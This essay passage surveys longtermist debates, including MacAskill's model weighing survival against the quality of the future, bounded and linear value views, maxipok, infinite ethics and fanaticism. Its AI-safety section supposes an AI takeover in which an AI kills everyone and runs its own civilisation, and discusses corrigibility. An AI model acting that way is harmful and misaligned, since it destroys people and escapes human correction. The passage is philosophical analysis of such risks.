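### If later centuries are bad

Thorstad, Chappell and Tarsney disagree about the size of what is at stake, that is, how much of the future we should expect to protect by acting now. Their arguments do not affect the value of each century.

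If v is negative, a high continuing risk limits the harm from survival, just as it limits the benefit when v is positive. Removing a 20% risk this century does one century's worth of harm if the risk stays at 20%, but 2,000 centuries' worth in a time of perils where the risk later falls to 0.01%. That is why several of Rethink Priorities' 18 premises are about value, including that human lives will be good and that the lives of animals and digital minds will not be too bad.

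## Surviving compared with living well in the long run

People can improve the long-term future by making humanity more likely to survive, or by making the future better if it does. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, compares the two. People who care about the distant future have mostly worked on survival, but MacAskill argues that the quality of the future deserves about as much priority.

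### A model with two factors

MacAskill reduces the comparison to one multiplication:

**expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value if we survive**

"Surviving" means getting through this century without extinction or anything else that guarantees a future of almost no value. The second factor, living well in the long run, is measured as a percentage of the "best feasible future", which is what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of the ways they could go. Extinction counts as 0% and the best feasible future as 100%.

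As an illustration, MacAskill suggests an 80% chance that we survive and, if we do, a future 10% as good as it could be. These figures are close to his own view.

| | Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Survival is certain | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| The survivors' future is perfect | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

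Perfecting the survivors' future would do 36 times as much good as removing all the risk. Raising the value of that future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain. Nobody can solve either problem completely, but the ratio is the same for solving 1% of each.

*Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) compares the gain from making the future perfect with the gain from making survival certain. With a 65% chance of surviving and a future worth 50% of a perfect one, the first gain is only 1.9 times the second. With 99% and 1%, it is 9,801 times the second. The first gain is larger only if we are closer to certain survival than to a perfect future. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks survival is much less likely. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective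 Altruism Forum, he put the chance that AI wipes out all life on Earth this century at about 90% without a moratorium. If the chance of surviving is 10% and the future is worth 10%, the two gains are equal, at nine percentage points each.

The number of future lives cancels out of this comparison, as it did when Bostrom compared safety with speed. If the best feasible future contained a thousand times as many lives, and every other future grew in proportion, the ratio would still be 36. The number matters here only if the survivors' future falls short of the best because it contains too few lives.

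The percentages can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, warns against thinking of a future worth 0.001% of the best as barren, since it could still be far better than the world today and all the joy in it would be real. A future is worth 10% if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks that gamble is much worse than a guaranteed good future must value that future at more than 10%.

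Survival may be worth even less than the model suggests, because the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may also have the poorest prospects. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk is still 20% and the average value 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. MacAskill admits that higher risk could instead go with better futures. If AI needs surprisingly little computing power, takeover is more likely, but a future that avoids it could also achieve more with the same resources.

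### How a good future could fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against a view most people would probably hold, that a peaceful and prosperous future would be worth much more than 10% of the best one. To test this view, they describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time. These people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

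Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even an abundant and peaceful world could have a terrible flaw that its inhabitants do not notice. Many past societies kept slaves and subjugated women, and often even the victims did not see this as wrong. A future society might treat digital minds as property. It might instead give them the vote and soon be governed by them, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

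A society could also be wrong about what makes a life good. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no real autonomy and never grow. If a good life needs knowledge and friendship, this future loses almost all its potential value. But if only happiness matters, a civilisation of artists and scholars would be wasting resources that could have supported happiness machines. The model can include meaning here, as Bostrom's calculation did, if meaning is one of the goods a life can contain. People could then survive and be happy, as in Nozick's experience machine, and still miss most of the value that was possible.

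The essay suggests that the value of the future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors each score 90%, the product is 59%. If one drops to 10%, the product falls to 7%, although the average is still 74%. Similarly, a person with good health, money and friends can have a bad life because of severe depression.

How much value a single flaw removes depends heavily on the choice to multiply the factors together. Multiplying seems right for the number of people and their happiness, since a happy society with no members is worth nothing. It is less convincing for diversity. If everyone were happy and free but lived in much the same way, the world would be duller, but it seems wrong to say it had lost nine-tenths of its value.

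### Why size is not enough on a linear view

On a linear view, twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good, so common-sense utopia falls short simply because it is small. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

Settling every galaxy would not be enough either, because people could use the resources poorly. Suppose the best use of a star produces 1,000 units of value and an ordinary good use produces one. A civilisation that settled all 20 billion galaxies and used them in the ordinary way would achieve 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. One that settled half of them and used them perfectly would achieve 50%.

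Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of resources is probably distributed very unequally. Wealth and city sizes are distributed this way, with a few cases far above the rest, and experiences may be too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said something similar about the seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that Russell and Dostoevsky were exaggerating, but point out that the two writers had very similar brains, and other kinds of mind might be capable of much greater joy.

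*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, is more cautious. It takes no position on "extremity of the best", the claim that the best uses of resources produce more than a thousand times as much value as other likely good uses. Some evidence counts against this claim. The perceived brightness of a light grows much more slowly than its physical intensity, and pleasure may behave similarly.

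The paper also describes a choice between ten years that are all as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral experience. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times as good as those moments should choose the three days. Few people would find that obvious. But human beings did not evolve to be as happy as possible, so our preferences may be a poor guide to how good experience could be.

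MacAskill and Assadi also warn against confusing possible uses of resources with likely ones. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors will probably still make one. So even if the best uses of resources are a tiny fraction of possible uses, future people may choose something close to them.

If people settled every galaxy and made ordinary use of them, a tenfold gap, not a thousandfold one, would be enough to produce the 10% in MacAskill's example.

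### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that very few likely futures (roughly, fewer than 1%) are even half as good as the best feasible one. A view is "easygoing" if it implies that many likely futures are at least half as good. They count only futures in which people make no more effort than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it turns out to be.

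Fussiness therefore describes how small the target is, and people could still hit a small target by aiming at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. The 10% estimate also depends on the claim that future people probably will not aim well, which MacAskill and Moorhouse defend in another essay.

Linear views are fussy because they hold that a great future requires most of the reachable galaxies and nearly the best use of them. Bounded views, on which total value has a limit, might seem easygoing, because if common-sense utopia already gets us most of the way to that limit, there is little left to gain.

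MacAskill is drawn to such a limit. In the symposium, he compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size. On a linear view the gamble is twice as good, but he finds it hard to accept that anyone should choose it. He adds that views without this implication also have serious problems.

A bounded view is easygoing only if the limit applies to the difference that humanity makes. If it applies instead to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost a straight line over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice, much as Tarsney and Thomas found for the average view.

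Even then, it matters how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose the limit is 100, a utopia around one star is worth 50, and each further star closes half of the remaining gap. Bad things follow the same pattern below zero. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars. The table compares applying the limit to good and bad things separately with subtracting the bad from the good before applying it.

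| Future | Good things | Bad things | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good star | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10²² good stars | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, but one star is bad | 100 | −50 | 50 | 100 |
| The same, but ten stars are bad | 100 | −99.9 | 0.1 | 100 |

If the view counts goods and bads separately, using one star in 10²² for bad ends is enough to lose half the future's value. The same share of the world's wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, is less than a ten-millionth of a dollar. Such a view is extremely fussy, but about misery rather than size.

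Counting good and bad things jointly produces an easygoing but strange view. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balance a million galaxies of happiness, the total is zero, yet adding one happy star makes it jump to 50. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a serious problem. They also think it implausible that badness has a limit. If it has none, a joint view may favour extinction, because even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

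"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that most plausible views are fussy. It shows well how hard it is to write down an easygoing formula. But it is strange for one bad star to spoil 10²² good ones, and it isn't clear that separate counting is more believable than the alternative. Someone who is confident that common-sense utopia is at least half as good as anything could be may reasonably conclude that philosophers have not yet found the right formula.

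### Futures that nobody can compare

The model assumes that of any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "a very substantive assumption". Consider a quiet future of monasteries and gardens and a restless one of science and exploration. Perhaps neither is better and they aren't equally good either, as with the jobs in Paris and Rome in the earlier example. It may then make no sense to say that one future is worth 40% of the other.

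Incomparability would put the factor of 36 in doubt, because the calculation needs a single number for the value of the survivors' future. Some views that leave certain pairs of outcomes unranked still allow this kind of measurement, so the amount of doubt would depend on how many pairs nobody can rank. Incomparability would not show that a great future is easy to reach, and a future of monasteries could still be much better than one full of misery.

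Uncertainty about the right moral view causes a similar difficulty. The essay describes a cautious option and an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table scores both using the essay's illustrative values, with the best feasible future at 100, and treats the dystopia as the worst feasible future.

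| Moral view | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of dystopia | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.01 | −100 | 5 | 60 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 80 | −100 | 77 | 60 |
| Limit on good only | 80 | −1 million | 77 | −99,930 |

Someone who is unsure which view is right has to combine these scores, but a score of 60 on one view may not mean the same as 60 on another. If 100 represents the same amount of value on all three, the cautious option scores much higher. A method that compares the views two at a time gives more weight to the view without a limit and favours the ambitious option. Moorhouse and MacAskill lean towards methods that give the view without a limit more influence over choices between good futures, but they avoid firm conclusions.

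People who hold a person-affecting view can also prioritise improving the future over preventing extinction. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, sees no benefit in creating happy people but wants things to go well for anyone who will exist. On his view, preventing extinction saves billions of people, while improving the future could help far more. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do now changes *who* will exist, so we would not be benefiting any particular future person. St Jules replied that on some "wide" person-affecting views, it is better for a happier person to exist than a less happy one in their place, even though neither has to exist.

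### Whether the future is all or nothing

Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that people who want to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, because then all that matters is which group ours falls into. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and rejects it.

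The paper gives an example of how Maxipok can go wrong. Suppose there is a 1% risk that terrorists will kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also lock in some authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future without the government is worth 100 provided people survive, its expected value is 99. With the government, the expected value is 95. Maxipok still recommends the government, even though the added safety is worth only 1 point and the loss of quality is worth 5.

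One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would gradually discover what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A related defence is that very rich people run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on moral causes. But they could support the wrong causes, such as endless temples to a favourite god.

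Another defence assumes that value has an upper limit and that most decent futures would come close to it. This defence has the same problems with misery as other bounded views. If badness has no limit, bad futures could also differ enormously in how bad they are, so they would not form a single group.

The last defence is extremity of the best, the idea that only the best use of resources produces much value. If so, a civilisation seems to get either nearly everything or nearly nothing. MacAskill and Assadi answer that different groups may divide the resources. If people who control 30% of the galaxies make the best use of them and everyone else wastes theirs, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. Raising that share to 31% would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe. This seems to be the strongest part of the paper, because it holds even if the best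 uses of resources are a million times better than the rest.

A rule of thumb can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The world government example shows that maxipok can fail, but not that it fails often or that people would do better by trying to judge the quality of distant futures directly.

### Whether anyone can make the distant future better

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that people may have no idea how to improve the survivors' future, even if doing so would be worth 36 times as much.

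David Manheim (2025) argues in *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that we know the most likely causes of extinction and have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not bringing them about. But if we survive, the future could go in countless ways, and there is no "singular control knob" for its value. An action that helps in one future may do harm in another, and we cannot tell which is more likely. One reader replied with a list of successes, including the abolition of slavery and votes for women, but noted that these movements mostly worked by changing laws and customs in their own time.

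Mogensen raises the related worry in the symposium that extinction is permanent, but later generations can undo changes to values and institutions. Tarsney's cancelling events would then be much more common for improvements to society than for survival. MacAskill answers that this century may bring "lock-in", after which some values or institutions become practically permanent. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, much as it could preserve the dictator's regime in Greaves and MacAskill's example. Groups that settle other stars might also be able to hold them against any attacker, so the first division of space could last. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen is inclined to think extinction is at least as likely, though he says he has not thought about it much.

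Someone who rejects lock-in altogether loses part of the usual case for AI safety. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, people should work to keep *some* civilisation going. An AI that killed everyone and then ran a civilisation of its own would meet that aim.

MacAskill estimates that the shortfall in the survivors' future is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving, and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. He says the differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this would make improving the future about 100 times the better cause, yet he concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". This modest conclusion seems wiser than the literal one, since he describes the figure for neglectedness as a rough guess and tractability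 as the least certain of the three.

His best reason for optimism is the history of AI safety. A decade ago there was almost nowhere to work on the risk of AI takeover, and he doubted anyone could do much about it. Researchers then found practical problems to study, and dozens of organisations now work on them. He admits a new field might take too long to produce results if superintelligence arrives soon.

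A reader called Rafael asks in the discussion thread why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a great future with sailing to a remote island. Rafael would prefer to improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better waters, even if it never reaches the island. Moorhouse answers that increasing the chance of a great future is only a rough guide to doing the most good, and that people should not take desperate gambles to reach one. He hopes that aiming high and making steady improvements will usually require the same actions. Rafael notes that they could sometimes conflict, because the nearest improvement may lead away from the best future.

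### What this changes for AI safety

AI safety is hard to classify as work on either survival or the quality of the future. In March 2025, the forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week* on whether it is better to reduce "the chance of our extinction" or to improve the futures in which we survive. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI. Moorhouse put the chance of such an extinction this century at much less than 1%, because even a disastrous takeover would probably leave AI survivors. Since "we" could survive under this definition even if every human died, one contributor to the week's *Discussion Thread* concluded that reducing existential risk from AI is almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive.

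In MacAskill's model, a takeover instead counts as a failure to survive if the resulting future is worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one. This would include a takeover by an AI that filled the galaxies with paperclips. But if an AI killed everyone and created a civilisation worth 5% of the best feasible future, that would count as survival, so preventing the takeover would count as improving the future given survival. MacAskill admits that this is unintuitive but finds the alternatives worse.

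MacAskill wants developers to give AI systems values that would still lead to a good future if people lost control, and that would help society reflect and correct its mistakes if people kept control. He therefore thinks advanced AI should have good values of its own as well as being "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI that always obeyed its owner would be safe from the owner's point of view, but it would also carry out a tyrant's orders.

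Who holds power therefore matters as well as survival, and the two can conflict. Suppose that putting all advanced AI under one government would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, because no rival developers would be racing to build it. If this also reduced the value of the survivors' future from 10% to 8% of the best feasible value, the expected value would fall from 8% to 7.2%. Safety advocates who considered only the chance of survival would support the plan. With these odds of survival, it would be worth supporting only if the survivors' future had at least 8.9% of the best feasible value.

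MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia" rather than imposing a particular utopia. Viatopia is a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and society can still find its way to a much better future. To get there, he recommends work on preventing AI-enabled coups, on the rights of digital minds and on how countries will share resources in space.

The same concerns affect when to pause AI development. In the discussion thread, one participant favours a pause now, partly because AI may learn mathematics and persuasion faster than philosophy, where feedback is slow and nobody agrees on the right answers. Society might then face many convincing but bad arguments just as it makes permanent decisions. Another participant would rather pause in about two years, when AI could help solve these problems, and thinks a later pause might do ten times as much good. The first participant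 replies that an early pause could make a later one easier to arrange.

Moorhouse says in the same thread that longtermism rarely determines his priorities among the topics Forethought studies. Many of these topics could matter enormously within our lifetimes, so even someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies has reason to care what AI systems value and who controls them.

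## What happens to the argument if the stakes are infinite

Every calculation so far has assumed that the total amount of value is finite, but it may be infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) report in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that an influential theory of the early universe implies that there are infinitely many near-perfect copies of anything that happens here. If so, the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, and adding or losing a trillion would not change the total. The argument for longtermism looked so powerful because the future is vast, but an infinite size seems to defeat it.

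Bostrom's 2011 paper "Infinite Ethics" is the best-known statement of the problem, which it calls "infinitarian paralysis". Anyone who judges actions only by the total value of the world would have to conclude that nothing we do makes the world better or worse. That would apply to saving one child from malaria as much as to preventing extinction, so longtermists are not the only people who need an answer.

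### Adding up differences

Suppose two worlds each contain infinitely many places, and every place has value 2 in the first world and value 1 in the second. Both totals are infinite, so a rule based only on totals ranks the worlds as equally good, although the first is better everywhere. Nearly everyone would agree that this ranking is a mistake.

Tarsney and Wilkinson describe a repair that almost every proposal in the field includes. To compare two worlds, we take the difference in value at each place and add up the differences, instead of comparing totals. A "place" can be a position in space and time or a person, and anything that exists in only one world counts as zero in the other.

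| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Every later place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A minus B | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The differences between A and B add up to 1, so A is better even though both totals are infinite. Saving a child's life likewise makes the world better, because the rest of the universe is the same either way and adds nothing to the difference.

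The method works only if the order of addition makes no difference. Suppose the differences are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on forever. If we add them in pairs, they come to zero. But there are infinitely many of each, so we could take two +1s for every −1 and never run out. The running total would then go 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and climb without limit. With two −1s for every +1, it would fall without limit. The numbers are the same each time, but which world comes out ahead depends on the order in which we add them, so we can't use the rule to rank the two worlds.

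### What the repairs cost

If we compare worlds person by person, the rule can rank very few worlds that contain different people. Suppose one world has infinitely many people at welfare level 2, and another has infinitely many other people at level 1. Each person in the first world adds 2 to the sum of differences, and each person in the second subtracts 1. Because there are infinitely many of both, the rule can't even rank the happier world as better. This is a serious limitation if, as MacAskill told St Jules, almost anything we do now changes who will exist.

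Comparing position by position avoids this problem when the two populations occupy the same positions, but it can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. For example, suppose an endless street has houses numbered in both directions, including negative numbers, with one person in each house whose welfare equals the house number. Everyone then gains one unit of welfare and moves up two houses. The person from house 5 now lives in house 7 at level 6, where the previous resident was at level 7. Every person is better off, yet every house has a resident who is one unit worse off than the previous one. So no rule can always favour what is better for every person and also always favour what is better at every position.

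The street example is also a problem for impartiality. If everyone stays in their own house and gains one unit of welfare, there is still exactly one person at each level. Someone who thinks it never matters *who* has which level would have to say that nothing has improved, although everyone has gained. Most proposals give up this strong form of impartiality.

Another repair is to add up the value by location. We total the value inside a sphere in each world, let the sphere grow, and prefer the world whose total stays ahead once the sphere is large enough. This settles many cases that a simple sum of differences cannot. Tarsney and Wilkinson compare an unequal society, in which welfare alternates between 2 and 6 forever, with a more equal one, in which it alternates between 3 and 4. The differences are −1, +2, −1, +2 and so on, and we could reorder them to favour either society. If the people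 stand in a line and we count outwards from one end, the running total is −1, +1, 0, +2, +1, +3 and so on, and the unequal society stays ahead after the third person.

The drawback is that location now affects value. Take infinitely many good lives worth +1 each and infinitely many bad ones worth −1 each. If they alternate along the line, the running total never rises above 1. If two good lives come before each bad one, the total grows without limit. Rearranging the same lives could therefore turn a worthless world into an infinitely good one.

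Uncertainty adds a further conflict, between improving everyone's prospects and choosing what is sure to turn out better. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, person 1 gets 4 units. If it happens on the second, person 2 gets 8, and the prize doubles with each further toss. Everyone else gets nothing. Each of infinitely many people has an expected gain of 2, which is better than getting 1 for certain. But however the coin lands, one person will win a finite prize and infinitely many others will get nothing, so it would have turned out better to give everyone 1.

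Tarsney and Wilkinson also cite a theorem about rankings of infinite worlds. It covers any ranking that counts a gain for everyone as an improvement and ranks a world the same if finitely many people in it swap levels of welfare. Such a ranking must either leave some pairs of worlds uncompared or be impossible to write down explicitly, so any such ranking that people could state and use will sometimes give no answer.

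### Whether longtermism survives

How much this matters depends on how much of the universe we can predictably affect. Nothing travels faster than light, and the universe seems to be heading for a state that can't support life as we know it, so our influence probably reaches only a finite region. If so, we can ignore everything outside that region, and the calculations by Bostrom and by Greaves and MacAskill work as before.

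Some versions of current cosmology complicate this, because random fluctuations might go on producing brains, and even whole galaxies, forever after life has died out. What we do today might affect which ones appear, but nobody can tell how, so the probability of any particular brain is the same whichever option we choose. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the sum of differences to probabilities, which lets us ignore places where our choice doesn't change them.

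We cannot rule out infinite effects that we could predict. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. These ideas are speculative, but if there is any chance that one of them is right, preventing extinction raises the chance that infinitely many people will exist. Infinite effects could also arise because, on some theories of rational choice, my decision is evidence of what my near-copies elsewhere will decide, and there may be infinitely many of them.

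If all those extra lives would be good, the rule implies that raising the probability of their existence from 50% to 51% is better than any finite benefit, which strengthens the case for longtermism. But if the lives would all be bad, the same change would be infinitely harmful.

A future with both good and bad lives is harder to evaluate, and much more likely. If there are infinitely many of each, the sum of differences doesn't determine whether making that future more likely is good, even if only one life in a trillion is bad, because a trillionth of infinity is still infinite. Adding up value within a growing sphere handles that example if the bad lives are spread thinly throughout, but it makes value depend on where lives are located.

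Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinity will either leave the usual argument for longtermism intact, perhaps even stronger, or undermine it by making many of our options impossible to compare. They are inclined to expect the first, but say nobody yet knows the correct rule. They also consider avoiding the problem by discounting the future, counting only people who will exist whatever we choose, ignoring very small probabilities, or giving up the idea that outcomes have impartial value. All of these weaken the case for longtermism, and they think all have worse drawbacks than the repairs do. Discounting the future, for example, doesn't help if the universe is infinite in space.

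Their cautious optimism seems reasonable. If a theory implied that no real choice is ever better than another, most people would reject the theory rather than give up saving lives. Still, the argument for longtermism becomes somewhat less simple, because it starts from the number of lives multiplied by their average value, and that product may not exist in an infinite world.

### Pascal's wager

Even if the universe is finite, a small chance of infinite value can upset the calculation. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal used such a chance in the seventeenth century to argue for believing in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that he was trying to show that belief is the best bet, not to prove that God exists.

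| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | Infinite | Finite |
| Bet against God | Finite | Finite |

Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. So even if the chance that God exists is one in a million, betting on God has infinite expected value, while betting against God has only finite expected value.

One weakness is that the same reasoning supports too many actions. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has a half chance of the infinite reward, and half of infinity is infinite, so the coin toss appears as good as belief. This repeats the mistake of treating a world of 2s and a world of 1s as equally good. The obvious correction is to treat a higher chance of the same infinite reward as better than a lower chance.

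That correction leaves open where to look for the reward. Another god might punish people who make Pascal's bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that the infinite reward could instead come from a "supreme pleasure machine" that works whatever its users believe. Once we count even tiny chances of infinite value, we need to compare every possible way of getting it, and we have hardly any evidence about most of them.

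### Recklessness and timidity

Enormous finite rewards raise much the same problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely increases the risk, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

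We can avoid this ending only by refusing one of the trades or denying that a series of improvements leaves us better off than when we started. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it implies that we should sometimes refuse a tiny extra risk, no matter how much larger the prize would be. They call it "reckless" if it implies that we should always give up a sure thing for a large enough prize, however small the chance of winning. Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism.

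A linear view combined with expected value is reckless. A bounded view is timid, since a prize close to the limit leaves almost nothing to gain. Suppose ten billion years of happy life comes very close to the limit. A coin toss could then give either of these results:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10¹⁰ happy years | One hour of misery |
| Option 2 | 10⁸⁰ happy years | One hour and one second of misery |

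A bounded view can imply that it is better to give up a huge number of happy years than to accept a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

Timid theories can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certainly right that the past was wonderful too. Its people can either slightly benefit everyone alive or choose an option that benefits a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. On a bounded view, a wonderful past would put the world's value near its upper limit, so helping everyone would add almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose the option that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true.

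Reckless theories have trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a half chance of 2 units, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite although every prize is finite. Suppose someone has tickets for two separate draws. Whatever the first ticket pays, it would be worth swapping that prize for the second ticket before the second draw. Yet before either draw, the second ticket is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a version of this problem, even if it doesn't rank options by expected value.

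Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of a huge finite prize is better than a guaranteed smaller one, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to produce infinite value. If they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably keep looking and never build the utopia, even as they grew more confident that they would fail.

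Being unsure which moral theory is right may not avoid the problem. Suppose we score each option on every moral theory we find at all credible, then average the scores, giving each theory a fixed weight. If one theory's scores have no upper limit, neither does the average, however small that theory's weight. Beckstead and Thomas think it would be fair to treat this as a reason to doubt averaging.

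### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000. The donor can give it to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life, or to researchers studying a form of matter that may be common in the far future, which would have a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful people live. Wilkinson's intuition is to save the life, but he argues that funding the research is better, even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

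He thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. This is a fair reason to trust our intuitions less, but it doesn't show that they are wrong here. Someone could learn to take a 1% risk seriously and still refuse to let a child die for a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

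Wilkinson relies more on what rejecting fanaticism commits people to. Suppose I would give up a sure benefit worth one unit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough prize, but would not give up a sure benefit worth 1,000 units for the same chance of *any* prize. Multiplying every value in the first choice by 1,000 produces a choice I would refuse, so I must treat two choices with the same structure differently.

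I could avoid this by refusing to give up any sure benefit, however small. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower probability is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

He also revives an old argument about ancient Egypt. If I reject fanaticism, my choice between two charities may depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, even though neither charity can affect them, so I might have to study Egyptology before donating. The utopia with its doubtful history has the same problem.

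Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this kind of argument and another of Wilkinson's. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson answers objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell and maintains that the Egyptian argument is still compelling.

The claim that two choices with the same structure deserve the same answer is less secure than Wilkinson suggests. People accept a bounded view because they think the size of the stakes should make a difference. But the arguments do show that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, and calling a conclusion "fanatical", though accurate, doesn't refute it.

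### Whether AI safety needs tiny probabilities

A conclusion can depend on a vast number of future lives without depending on a tiny probability. Some well-known longtermist examples use both. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that if humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percent might be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. The donor in Thornley's example raised the chance of survival by one in ten quadrillion. A person who rejects fanaticism can reject such comparisons without taking a position on AI.

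The probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are usually much larger. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low figures, $1 billion of careful spending lowers the risk by one in 100,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the same spending lowers it by one in 2,000. Governments and companies routinely spend money to reduce risks of about that size.

One donor's effect is far smaller. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, a $100 donation lowers the risk by one in 20 billion. It would be odd to call the donor a fanatic for this reason alone, since ten million people giving $100 each would provide the whole $1 billion. Similarly, one vote hardly ever decides a national election, but few people think it fanatical to vote for the better candidate.

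Wilkinson considers the objection that we live only once, too briefly for long shots to succeed. He replies that many people's choices together determine how the world goes, so a policy of taking good long shots can turn out well overall. This reply works best for independent gambles, such as a thousand separate medical research projects, of which a few will probably succeed. It works less well for AI safety, where all the donors are betting on the same event and every bet fails if AI kills everyone. The better defence is that the donors together could make survival noticeably more likely.

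That defence depends on how much AI safety work can change the odds. If the whole field could change them by only one in 10²⁰, supporting it for the sake of future lives would require something very like fanaticism. Someone could believe the effect is that small because they think the danger is negligible or because they think nobody knows how to reduce it. The dispute would then be about AI, and a theory of infinite value couldn't settle it.

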